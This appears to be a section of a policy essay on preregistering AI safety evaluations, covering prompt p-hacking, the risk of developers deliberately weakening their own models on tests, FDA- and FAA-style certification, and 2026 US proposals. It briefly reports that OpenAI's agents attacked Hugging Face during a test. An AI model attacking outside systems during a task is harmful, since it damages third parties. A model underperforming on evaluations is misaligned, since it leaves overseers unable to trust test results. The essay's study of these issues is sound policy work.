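A sealed plan can keep dangerous details and test questions from the public. But a developer that wrote its own test already knows every question, so it could train its model to do badly on them or avoid teaching it the skills they test. To prevent that, someone else would have to write the questions and keep them secret from the developer.

The short time before each release seems to be a bigger practical problem. Developers could file one standing plan for the tests they repeat on every model, then note only what has changed for each release.

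Frequent model releases might even help. Researchers who use language models to classify data can keep rewording the prompt until the model gives the answer they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that they register the prompt and settings, then run the analysis on the next suitable model to be released, because they cannot tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet.

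Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 models from four companies on two tasks with known answers. The first task was to identify which of 100 peer reviews were written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before the public had tools that could write them, so the correct number was zero. The second task was to pick the lower-calorie of two days in a food diary, which was the second day about half the time. They tried 11 set-ups on each model. When a set-up produced a false result on one model, it did not do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases (74%) on the first task and 32 of 44 (73%) on the second.

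Chance alone would produce nearly the same diary result. A set-up counted as producing a false result if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. If every answer were a coin toss, about 31% of set-ups would reach that mark by luck, and about 69% of those would miss it on the next model. The observed rate was 73%, which is hardly higher. So the test shows that a new model gets rid of lucky results, but it is weaker evidence about whether deliberate tricks carry over.

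Someone who registered a plan on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model. Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and the next eligible model came out six days later. Only one of the seven set-ups that had given false results on the previous model did so again on the new one.

Unlike these researchers, a developer testing its own models has the next model long before the public does, so it would have to file the plan before it started training that model. It might also be tempted to use a lazy prompt rather than one tuned to the quirks of a particular model. A tuned prompt may fail on the next model, but a lazy one will get poor results from nearly every model, so a standing plan could repeat the same weak test for years. The plan should therefore specify how hard testers must search for a good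 prompt, and developers should replace the questions once models get nearly all of them right.

With those conditions, short release cycles are a weak argument against registering automated tests, but they remain a problem for uplift studies that take months.

### Who could make developers register

Journal editors have no control over the reports that AI developers publish themselves. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that venues for AI research do not require preregistration, and Gringras describes the practice as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

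A regulator that could refuse approval would have much more influence. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how this could work for the most advanced models, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company would need permission before training a large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment for each one, which amounts to preregistration. After training, the company would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release.

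This system suits AI in some ways. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, so there would be few to review. Development also follows fairly standard stages. Starting the review before training makes sense too, because an unreleased model can do harm, unlike a drug in a warehouse. Someone can steal the model, or its developer can use it internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

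*Certified Safe* also identifies five major difficulties. Companies might use a model secretly without approval. The regulator would have to write a complete list of requirements, and someone would have to design reliable experiments for each. A rule based on computing power might cover models that are safe, and the process could slow American companies.

Designing reliable experiments is probably the hardest of these. The FDA asks a company to show that its drug works, then weighs that benefit against the harms found in trials. An AI regulator would mainly ask a company to show that its model can't do something, which Barnett and Thiergart think current tests cannot establish. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they propose that developers list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as the assumption that they have thought of every threat and brought out the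 model's full abilities. Outside experts would review the list, and development of high-risk systems would stop if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart also say that many of these assumptions can't be well justified today, so a regulator that took the proposal literally might approve very little.

A register needs far less than this. Its operator has to receive the plans and be able to notice when one is missing, but doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that the FDA's role in making companies produce information is particularly important for AI, where leading companies have reasons to avoid transparency. A government could copy that role without copying drug approval.

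The United States has so far done closer to the reverse, holding up models without publishing clear standards. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But soon afterwards, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic said the only practical way to comply was to shut the models down, and Fable stayed offline for weeks.

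*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the approach is licensing in disguise and may be worse than an "FDA for AI", which Londoño also opposes. The FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, whereas outsiders don't know what made Fable too dangerous or what would have made it safe enough. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also called the system "de facto" licensing and noted that the government had not released the text of its framework. A government that sets its standard after seeing a model has the same freedom as a developer that picks its threshold after seeing the score. Requiring both to file their criteria beforehand would benefit companies as well as the public.

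Two proposals in Washington would go further than the order. A House bill introduced on 10 November would require developers, before releasing a model, to give the National Security Agency access to it and information about their safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer could release it if the government missed the deadline.

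Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would have outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, regularly review developers and their models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a release only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of very serious harm. Neither MeriTalk nor Baker Botts describes a duty to file a test plan before testing begins, although either bill could add one fairly easily.

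It is uncertain whether Congress will pass anything like this. Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any federal effort will take, and that the states may move faster.
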